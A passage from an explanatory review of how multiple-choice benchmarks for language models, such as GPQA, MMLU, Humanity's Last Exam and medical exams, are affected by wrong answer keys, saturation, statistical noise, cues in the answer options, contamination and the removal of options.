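The filter can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, the system records a failure and the question goes forward. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the sound questions, 190 sound ones survive along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before human review. Reviewers then have to find the errors, but HLE's reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full.

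### Wrong keys

Researchers have since rechecked several of these tests. Gema and colleagues took 100 random items from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked them, tracing each item's original source where they could. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. Adjusting for subject size, they estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's items are faulty.

Some subjects have many more faulty items than others. In virology, 57 of the 100 items were faulty, 33 of them because the answer key was wrong. Many of these mistakes probably arose when software extracted questions from a textbook. In college chemistry, the extraction sometimes turned the second line of a question into option A and dropped the original option D. One logic item marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though the two formulas mean the same thing. Law and accounting items often rely on American rules without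 specifying the jurisdiction.

Gema and colleagues also show that removing bad items changes the ranking of models, and call this a critical issue. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first. But that subject had only 43 sound items left, and the model's 93% corresponds to 40 correct answers, one more than the models in fifth place, which scored 91%. Here the wrong keys matter more for the level of the scores, which rose from around 60% to around 90%, than for which model comes first.

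HLE has drawn more criticism. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, reviewed the test's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, HLE's builders found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They say the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between the two reviews comes from the counting rule. They estimate 15.4% for the whole test.

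For *HLE-Verified*, a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and many uncertain items were outside the reviewers' expertise, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the answer keys are wrong. Seven models gained between 8 and 12 points on the corrected test. On items where the question or key had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%.

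Some of that gain could come from the method, since the reviewers could see models' attempts when they decided which items needed correcting. All seven models ranked in the same order on the corrected test as on the original, except that the corrections broke a tie.

GPQA had more checking from the start, and its error rate is harder to estimate. Rein expected up to about a third of the full collection to contain mistakes. He estimates that 74% to 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range. The remaining uncertainty is about questions where a checker agreed with the writer for the wrong reason.

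Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad keys without consulting subject experts. They collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks and fitted a curve to each item:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model chooses the key, and θ is the model's overall ability. b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor, c, is roughly the chance of a lucky guess. The ceiling, d, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model chooses the key, which should be close to 1 on a sound item. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and flagged the item if the second fit was better. That happens when stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to reject the key.

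The method flagged six of the 165 Diamond items they could analyse. No expert has confirmed these, and the method can't distinguish an item with a wrong key from one that leads every strong model to the same wrong answer. On the other benchmarks, about 81% of the flagged items were judged to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, though mostly by another model, GPT-5.4. Land and Bikel also found that wrong keys from MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks that reuse its questions.

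### How wrong keys lower the ceiling

If a share w of a test's items have wrong keys, a candidate who knows every true answer scores 1 − w. At the error rate estimated for MMLU, that is about 93.5%. This limit is approximate because some faults lower the score by less than a wrong key does. For example, when an item has two defensible answers, this candidate still picks the keyed one about half the time. If all six flagged Diamond items have wrong keys and the rest are sound, the candidate scores 192 out of 198, or 97.0%.

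Rein does not think such errors make a test useless. Below the ceiling, a rising score still means that the model can answer more of the good questions. Above it, a model can gain only by choosing the same wrong answer as the question's writer. He suggests interpreting such gains as skill at predicting writers' mistakes. Memorising the published answer key would also raise the score, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which of the two happened.

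Answer options can sometimes make up for errors in a question. One GPQA question concerns Kraus operators, which describe how noise alters a quantum state. The question was worded incorrectly, and one of the expressions in the keyed answer was wrong. An expert checker still agreed with the key, and later said that a solver could have reached it by checking which choices met certain mathematical conditions. A physicist who wrote to Rein after the release also recognised the intended answer despite the error. The question would have been much harder to answer as its writer intended without the options, but they also mean that a candidate can be marked correct without deriving the result.

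Rein argues that scraping questions from the internet or having models write them often gives high agreement among experts on the answers but severely reduces validity, because the questions drift away from what the tester wanted to measure.

### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in 2023, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues. The table shows scores for the best or nearly best models since then. The last score is from Artificial Analysis, and those in between are from Vals AI. The final column corrects each score for guessing among four options.

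| Model | Released | GPQA accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 34% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second half of 2026 | 96.3% | 95% |

Much of the rise came in 2024 and 2025, when companies began training models to work through a problem at length before answering. In Vals AI's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with this extended reasoning and 79.6% without it.

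Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. *The Metanym Game* (2026) proposes a different kind of benchmark and includes a GPQA run for comparison. The researchers initially cut off replies at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of the 198 items right, or 41%, because 103 of its replies ended without a readable answer and counted as wrong. When the researchers reran those questions, the score rose to about 81%. Vals AI's 95.5% for a preview of the same model came from a different set-up.

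In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI ran a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times and found an average score of 55%. Anthropic had reported 65%, and Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings. Such differences are usually smaller. When Epoch AI later compared developers' reported scores with its own for eight models released up to 2025, the largest difference was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. It concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare, at least on this benchmark and for the one model per company that it checked.

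### How much of a lead is luck

If a model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is p, and a test draws n of them at random, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the top score of 96.3% on Diamond's 198 items, the standard error is √(0.963 × 0.037/198), or about 1.34 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 2.6 points either way, so the true figure could reasonably lie between about 93.7% and 98.9%. This formula is a little crude so near 100%, and a better approximation, the Wilson interval, gives 92.7% to 98.2%.

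Running a model many times averages out the randomness in its replies but does not remove this uncertainty, because the 198 questions stay the same. Another 198 questions by the same writers would have suited some models better than others.

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, so it is better to compare them only on the questions that one answered correctly and the other didn't. On Vals AI's list, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 189 correct answers and Claude Opus 5 averages 185. Suppose that this lead of four comes from six questions that only Gemini answered correctly and two that only Claude did. If the models were equally good, each of those eight questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time, which is too often for the lead to be a good reason to choose one model over the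 other.

A longer test would reduce the margin of error, but cutting it to half a point would take about 5,500 questions. At GPQA's rate of roughly $200 per question, writing and checking them would cost over a million dollars, and more if the builders discarded as many as they did for Diamond. Even then, errors in the answer key might hide the differences that the extra questions were meant to reveal.

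### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is saturated by any reasonable estimate. The top score of 96.3% is less than two questions below the 97.0% ceiling that the six flagged answer keys would imply. On Vals AI's list, 26 models exceed 90%, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, scores 88.9%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

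Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated and argues that the trouble extends to similar benchmarks. These are built from text-only problems that have easily graded answers and that human experts can solve in a few hours but models cannot. Such problems have become hard to find. The article recommends giving up at least one of these features, for example by using images, much longer tasks, work that needs human judges, or problems that no person has solved.

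HLE has lasted longer, but its scores have also climbed quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 46.4% on 1 May 2026, according to Scale AI figures given in an encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*. In September 2026 the builders released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. These scores are not directly comparable with the older ones, because removing faulty questions alone raises scores. HLE's builders say a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

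## Can a model pick the right option without the knowledge being tested?

To answer a multiple-choice item correctly, a model needs only some reason to prefer the correct option to the others. It may know the fact being tested, but it could also notice something about how the options are written, rule some of them out, guess the question from the options, or recall the whole item from its training data.

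*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which item belongs in a recycling bin. The options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that sees only the options could choose the can because it is the only drink, which takes no knowledge of recycling. Or it could notice that the other three items are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. This takes most of the knowledge that the question is supposed to test.

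Eliminating wrong options takes some knowledge of the subject, but less than a correct answer suggests. A model that knows spiders don't eat grass can discard an option that says they do, which improves its odds even if it doesn't know the answer.

### A classifier that never sees the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model can pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on lists of options without the questions. If a benchmark had separate training items, they used those. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half. The last column below corrects their results for guessing.

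| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The same method reached 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, without the image or the question.

If right and wrong options had exactly the same statistical make-up, no classifier could beat chance. For a two-option test such as TruthfulQA v2, there is a simple formula for the best possible accuracy when the key comes first half the time:

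best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of option pairs with the key first and with the key second. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An accuracy of 83% implies a distance of at least 0.66. Chandak and colleagues note that any single classifier gives only a lower bound, because another might be more accurate.

Turner and Kurzeja had already shown that picking the odd one out of TruthfulQA's original four options often gave the right answer, which led to a second version with one wrong option. But many of TruthfulQA's options are complete claims, such as that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system. A model that knows which claim is true can answer without seeing the question, so some of the 83% may reflect the knowledge the benchmark was meant to test.

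The classifier beat chance by more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that the wrong answers GPT-4 Turbo added are the reason. The correct answers mostly come from existing exams, so a difference in style can reveal which options were added. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) raises the same concern about style and recommends producing all the options in a consistent way.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the classifier recognised all six added options as machine-written, it would only have to choose among the original four, and could score about the 39% it got on MMLU. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro. The match is only suggestive, because MMLU-Pro also leaves out easy MMLU questions and includes some from other sources.

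Mixed authorship can't be the only cause, though. In YourBench, a model writes the question and all the options from a document, and the classifier still reached 61% on YourBench's replica of MMLU. Models evidently write correct answers differently from incorrect ones even when they write both, although work by Zotos and colleagues suggests that the size of such cues depends heavily on which model writes them.

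Chandak and colleagues contrast SuperGPQA with GPQA, whose builders took explicit measures against these shortcuts. GPQA also has only 448 items, so a classifier has few examples to learn from. A low classifier score on GPQA would therefore be weaker evidence that shortcuts are absent than a low score on MMLU.

### Whether models use the cues when they can read the question

Cues can raise a model's score only on items that it could not otherwise answer. If a model used them as well as the trained classifier, the correction for guessing would need the classifier's accuracy, s, in place of the chance level. With m for the model's accuracy and k for the share of answers it knows, that gives

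k = (m − s) / (1 − s)

The top models score 91% on MMLU-Pro. If s is 41%, their k is 85%, compared with 90% under blind guessing. So even if these models made full use of the cues, assuming blind guessing would overstate their knowledge by only about five points. For a model that scores 60%, the estimate would fall much further, from 56% to 32%. These estimates assume that the cues work equally well on items the model knows and items it doesn't.

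Most models probably use these cues less than the classifier did, because it was trained on thousands of options with the answers marked and a model in ordinary use has not been. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without this training, compared with 41% with it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the cues when it also has the question.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models rely on the options alone, using pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In one pair, both questions offer "the sun" and "the rain", and each option is correct once. A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times and get exactly one right, whatever cues the options contain.

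They found the pairs by searching 7,611 questions from six commonsense benchmarks for items in which the key of each closely matched a distractor of the other. This gave 820 questions. They then compared how 12 open models ranked on the original questions and on the pairs, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that keep their order from one test to the other, and D is the number that swap. Twelve models form 66 pairs. The result was 0.88 when each prompt included five worked examples, so about 62 pairs kept their order and four swapped. With ten examples it was 0.91. A model that depended on the options much more than the others would have dropped far in the ranking, and no model did.

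This is good evidence about rankings but weaker evidence about scores, because if all 12 models gained equally from the cues, their order would stay the same and every score would still be too high. The models were also fairly small, dating from 2023 and 2024, and the questions tested common sense. Balepur and Rudinger expect the result to extend to benchmarks such as MMLU, where models do less well without the question, but did not test this.

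Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, only the answer options. Every model beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better when they could also read the question. On the graduate-level SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well without the question as with it when they had to answer immediately. Much of these models' ordinary score could therefore come from the options. Seeing the question helped them noticeably more when they reasoned first.

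The researchers also read 180 samples of the reasoning that three models wrote while answering ARC items without the question. Some of it relied on shallow cues, as critics fear. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options or tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed a question and chose correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Shallow cues were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

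A model's written reasoning may not have produced its answer. But the samples passed some standard checks, and GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues used this distinction to count shortcuts more strictly in the BenchMarker audit. They flagged an item if models chose the correct answer without seeing the question but guessed a question that differed from the real one. Models could solve 83% of TruthfulQA items from the options alone, but only 6% of items were flagged. Across 12 benchmarks, the share of flagged items ranged from 4% to 23%, with MMLU at 9% and SuperGPQA at 10%. Removing these items did not change the ranking of ten models.

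The models probably got some of the flagged items right by luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would choose the correct answer on about 16% of items. The strict count could also be too low, because it excludes items as harmless when the models reconstruct the question, which they might do from memory.

### A test on an organ that does not exist

A model may have been trained on the facts behind any real medical question, or on the question itself. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote an outline of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Together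 they produced 488 questions, which they also translated into French. The researchers did not give the textbooks to the models they tested.

Those models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who also hadn't seen the textbooks each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what blind guessing would give.

The researchers then gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the same items with and without the stem. It scored 70.1% with the stem and 46.5% from the options alone, so nearly half of its advantage over chance did not depend on the stem. In its written reasoning, it sometimes preferred very specific answers on the grounds that these are often correct in exams. It also invented facts about the organ. Elsewhere it applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the imaginary "Glianorexiditis", roughly as a doctor might with a new disease, and this occasionally led it to the right answer.

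The design rules out memory of the items and of facts about the organ, which leaves a mixture of exam technique and general medical reasoning. The physicians' results don't separate the two well, because the physicians said they had resorted to guessing.

A bigger weakness is that models wrote the questions. The two physicians rated their quality close to 7 out of 7, but Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that another model can easily tell model-written options apart, through differences that people don't seem to notice. A model that scores 64% on the Glianorex questions therefore might not score 64% on human-written questions about a disease that wasn't in its training data.

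Models that did well on the Glianorex also tended to do well on MedQA, and scores on one test accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores on the other. Griot and colleagues suggest that progress on medical benchmarks may come partly from better pattern recognition, but more capable models would probably do better on both tests anyway. The comparison used models from 2023 and 2024, and the follow-up included DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025, so the exact scores are of little use for judging current models.

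### Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions and confirmed that this option was correct in 68 of them. On those 68, the accuracy of six models, all prompted to reason step by step, fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 70B had the largest, from 55 to 29.

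Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons through the clinical problem should score the same, because the problem is unchanged. This seems too strict. In their example, the original answer, "Reassurance", was removed. A doctor who correctly decides on reassurance and can't find it among the options still has to judge whether each of the others is wrong or merely second best. Exams often ask for the best answer, and a second-best option can look acceptable once the best one is gone. "None of the above" makes items harder for people too, so without human scores on the altered items, we can't easily tell how much of the drop is peculiar to models.

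Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, had earlier made the same change to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from an unpublished Spanish university-entrance collection. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 66% to 9% on the English version of MMLU. Since guessing would have given about 25%, the model must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is rarely correct.

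The substitution therefore measures both whether a model can reject every distractor and how readily it chooses this sort of option. A tester can separate the two by also counting how often the model chooses "none of the above" when that option is wrong. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark about predicting how conversations will develop, includes this check. Its five models chose the option on 53% to 99% of the items where it was correct and on at most 11% of those where it was not, so they clearly weren't choosing it whenever they were uncertain. A similar check is possible in medicine if a test mixes altered and intact questions, as the 500-question MedQA sample for *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) did.

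The drop may well be smaller for newer models. In both substitution studies, the smallest losses were among models trained to reason at length before answering, as the leading models now are. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72% to 60%. These losses are still large. The newest models in either study are from early 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) lists the substitution as a direction for further work.

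### Items that models may have seen before

In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues also checked for contamination by searching the web for up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. GPT-5 judged whether the item itself appeared in the results, not just the fact behind it. They found 47% of TruthfulQA, 45% of MMLU and 39% of ARC online, but only 6% of SuperGPQA and none of HellaSwag. Items from student exams were especially common because study sites copy them. In a comparison with human searches, 86% of the items the method flagged were online, but it missed many others, so the true rates are probably higher.

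Ten models averaged 81% on the items found online and 76% on the others. On MMLU, they averaged 85% and 75%. Memorization could explain some of the difference, but the questions on study sites may also be easier or cover better-known facts. If each benchmark counts equally, the average gap is only about two points, and on SuperGPQA the models did no better on items found online. Removing the online items did not change the ranking of the ten models.

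Finding an item on the web doesn't prove that a model memorised it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers had GPT-4o reword MMLU questions, on the assumption that a model relying on familiar wording would do worse. GPT-4o's own score rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, but it may have made the questions clearer or easier for itself.

Riddles provide more direct evidence of memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words of existing riddles and measured how closely they reproduced the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle, and the less likely it was to solve an altered version to which the familiar answer no longer applied. Accuracy can therefore drop on altered items because memory interferes, as well as because it no longer helps.

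This may partly explain why accuracy fell further on MMLU than on the private Spanish questions when "none of the other answers" replaced the correct answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the difference as a sign of contamination. But the two collections also differ in subject and level, which could produce the seven-percentage-point gap even if no model had seen any of the questions.

Writing new questions is a cleaner way to rule out memorized answers. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) compared 50 questions from a published board-review book with 50 that the investigators wrote and kept private until after the tests. In February 2026 they gave all 100 questions, in English and Turkish, to five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

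The models correctly answered 98.4% of the published questions and 97.0% of the new ones, a difference of 1.4 points. The 90% confidence interval for that difference ran from 4.1 points worse on the new questions to 1.3 points better, within the margin of five points either way that the researchers had chosen in advance as educationally negligible. Models don't need to have memorised published questions to score very highly on this kind of exam.

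The study is less informative about whether memory helps at all. A model that can already answer an item gains nothing from having seen it, and these models could answer almost everything. They made only 23 errors in 1,000 answers, eight on published questions and 15 on new ones, and all 23 came from 12 of the 100 items. Memory could make more of a difference on a harder test. The new questions also had four options, so the result doesn't rule out help from cues or elimination.

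On each of the five items that two or more models got wrong, those models all chose the same wrong option. They may have learned the same false association or trained on some of the same material. On those items, asking a second model would have done little to catch the first one's mistake.

### Repairs that add new flaws

Item-writing guides for teachers advise making the options similar in content, which can remove a cue to the answer. In one ARC item, the question is what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the correct answer. One successful example doesn't show how well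 the method would work on a whole benchmark.

Repairs to entire benchmarks have had mixed results. In the BenchMarker audit, the ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, so the newer test is harder, as intended. But the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and an added distractor is "does not change". A model that picks the distractor is marked wrong for a correct answer, so some of MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty is unrelated to expertise.

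The audit used language models to find these faults. The models agreed only moderately with human judges about writing errors, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, has fewer items with several correct answers (4% versus 18%) but more with grammatical mismatches between question and options (79% versus 68%). Models given only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Filtering out the cues that one method finds can therefore leave many that another can use.

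Asking a model to fix the items did not work well either. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model TruthfulQA questions along with a list of the writing errors in each. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error. Such errors can affect how models rank. When the researchers removed every item with two or more errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first, and the overall ranking changed more than random removal would explain. Removing contaminated items or shortcuts had not changed the ranking, so benchmark builders have good reason to put more effort into careful writing.

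New questions prevent a model from relying on memorized answers, at least until the questions leak into training data. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that testers can regenerate when its items become stale. But the options in new items can still contain cues to the right answer.

Pairing questions, as Balepur and Rudinger did, is a more reliable way to stop models from exploiting those cues. If every set of options appears with two questions that have different answers, a model can't beat chance without reading the question. Finding two good specialist questions for the same options is hard. Dropping the options avoids the need for pairs, but brings back the problem of grading written answers.

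## What happens when the options are taken away?

Without the options, a model has to produce the answer to a multiple-choice question itself. It can no longer eliminate wrong options, spot the odd one out or pick one of four at random. Several research teams have tested models on the same questions with and without options, and average scores were lower without them every time. It is harder to determine how much of the drop reflects missing knowledge.

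### Recognising an answer and producing one

A pupil who cannot solve x³ − x = 24 can still answer the question if the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, by trying each one and finding that 3 works. Chandak and colleagues explain the difference between producing and recognizing an answer using the set of all correct answers to a question, which may include many wordings of the same idea. A model without options must write a member of that set, while a model given a multiple-choice item only has to tell one member from several wrong answers.

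Verifying that a single proposed answer is right is at least as hard as choosing among options, because anyone who can verify reliably can check each option and pick the one that passes. Someone who can choose correctly can't necessarily verify, because choosing lets them rely on one of the options being correct. When a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two.

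Producing the answer to an exam question is usually harder than picking it out from a list, but in other tasks producing can be easier than checking. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one of them an extra link, but it can be very hard to check whether two large networks that someone else drew have the same structure.

### Answer matching

Written answers are awkward to grade because the same idea can take many forms. A simple program can't tell that "g, towards the ground" means the same as "9.8 m/s² downward". Answer matching gives this job to a second language model:

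1. The tester discards questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?", and questions with several different right answers.
2. The model under test sees only the stem and writes an answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the stem, the written answer and the key, which now serves as a reference answer.
4. The matcher decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. The score is the share that match.

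Because the matcher has a reference answer, it only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit, while a model that judges without one has to work out for itself whether each answer is right.

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. A program can check these answers by fixed rules, so the true marks are known, and the problems also exist in a multiple-choice version. The team graded one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and measured how well each agreed with the true marks, using Scott's π:

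π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of questions on which two sets of marks agree, and E is the agreement expected by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Way of scoring | Agreement with the true marks (π) |
|---|---|
| Matcher: DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matcher: Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge with no reference answer | 0.72 |
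| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Answer matching put the model's accuracy at about 52%. At that level, a π of 0.97 means the marks differ on about 1.5% of questions, while a π of 0.26 means they differ on about a third. When ordinary multiple choice gave the wrong mark, 85% of the time it gave the model credit for a question the model could not answer without the options.

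Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, almost the same as answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. A model can therefore have nearly the same average accuracy on two tests while getting different questions right on each.

### Checking against human graders

Most specialist questions have answers in words, which no program can mark definitively, so Chandak and colleagues graded answers by hand. Two team members independently marked 800 written answers to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions against the reference answers. The written answers came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The graders used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each answer.

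The two graders also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer. Keeping only the questions that both graders agreed met these criteria left 126 of the 198 from GPQA Diamond and 493 of the 800 from MMLU-Pro. A model had already filtered the full MMLU-Pro set from 12,000 questions to about 5,500. The remaining questions lean towards science and engineering, where answers are more often unique.

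On these questions, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the leading ones' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Multiple-choice marks agreed with the humans least.

This is good evidence that matchers can replace human graders for this task. It is weaker evidence that the answers were true, because the graders were not specialists in every field and took the reference as correct. Any errors in the answer key would therefore carry over to free response. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities.

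Removing the options from the filtered GPQA questions lowered scores by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored only 60%. It also changed the rankings. Microsoft's WizardLM and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell sharply on GPQA, and Gemma 3 27B did so on MMLU-Pro, while some small commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models rose because companies tune them for chat.

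The models' replies also suggest how options help. With options, models usually solved the problem first as if it were an open question. If their answer was not on the list, they tried again or examined the options one at a time. A model can therefore use the list to detect a mistake and have another attempt. These extra steps made replies longer and more expensive, so answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a strong matcher.

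### Medical questions without their options

In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal reported a larger comparison in medicine. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers: OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Meta, Mistral and Google. Google's pair, MedGemma 4B and 27B, are specialised for medicine. The test used 2,576 questions: 1,273 from MedQA; 1,000 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams; and 303 from MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for American exam preparation.

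Each model answered every question with its four options and again without them. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the models tested, compared the written answers with the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. By dataset, it fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA and from 78.0% to 49.6% on MedBullets.

Every model lost at least 23 points. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, falling from 89.8% to 65.9%. The top four models kept their order, but MedGemma 27B dropped from fifth place to eighth, and OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. The average lead of the larger models over smaller models in the same family grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

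The two medical models lost the most, 40.0 points for MedGemma 4B and 37.6 for MedGemma 27B. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the options. That is possible, since such training may include many exam questions, but the evidence is weak. Both models come from one family, and on MedBullets the smaller one lost 28.4 points, the average for all twelve models.

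The MedGemma models may also have reasoned less. Without options, they used only about 180 and 210 tokens per question, including the question itself, roughly half as many as any other model. With options, they used about 1,600 and 1,800, though some of the increase came from longer prompts. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest loss at 36.8 points, went from about 5,700 tokens to 530. Short answers can't fully explain the losses, because GPT-5.6 Luna used fewer than 500 tokens without options and lost the least. But for the three models with the largest losses, removing the options probably changed the amount of reasoning as well as the format.

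### Guessing the question from its options

In the third part of the experiment, the models saw only the options and the type of exam, and had to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each new question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

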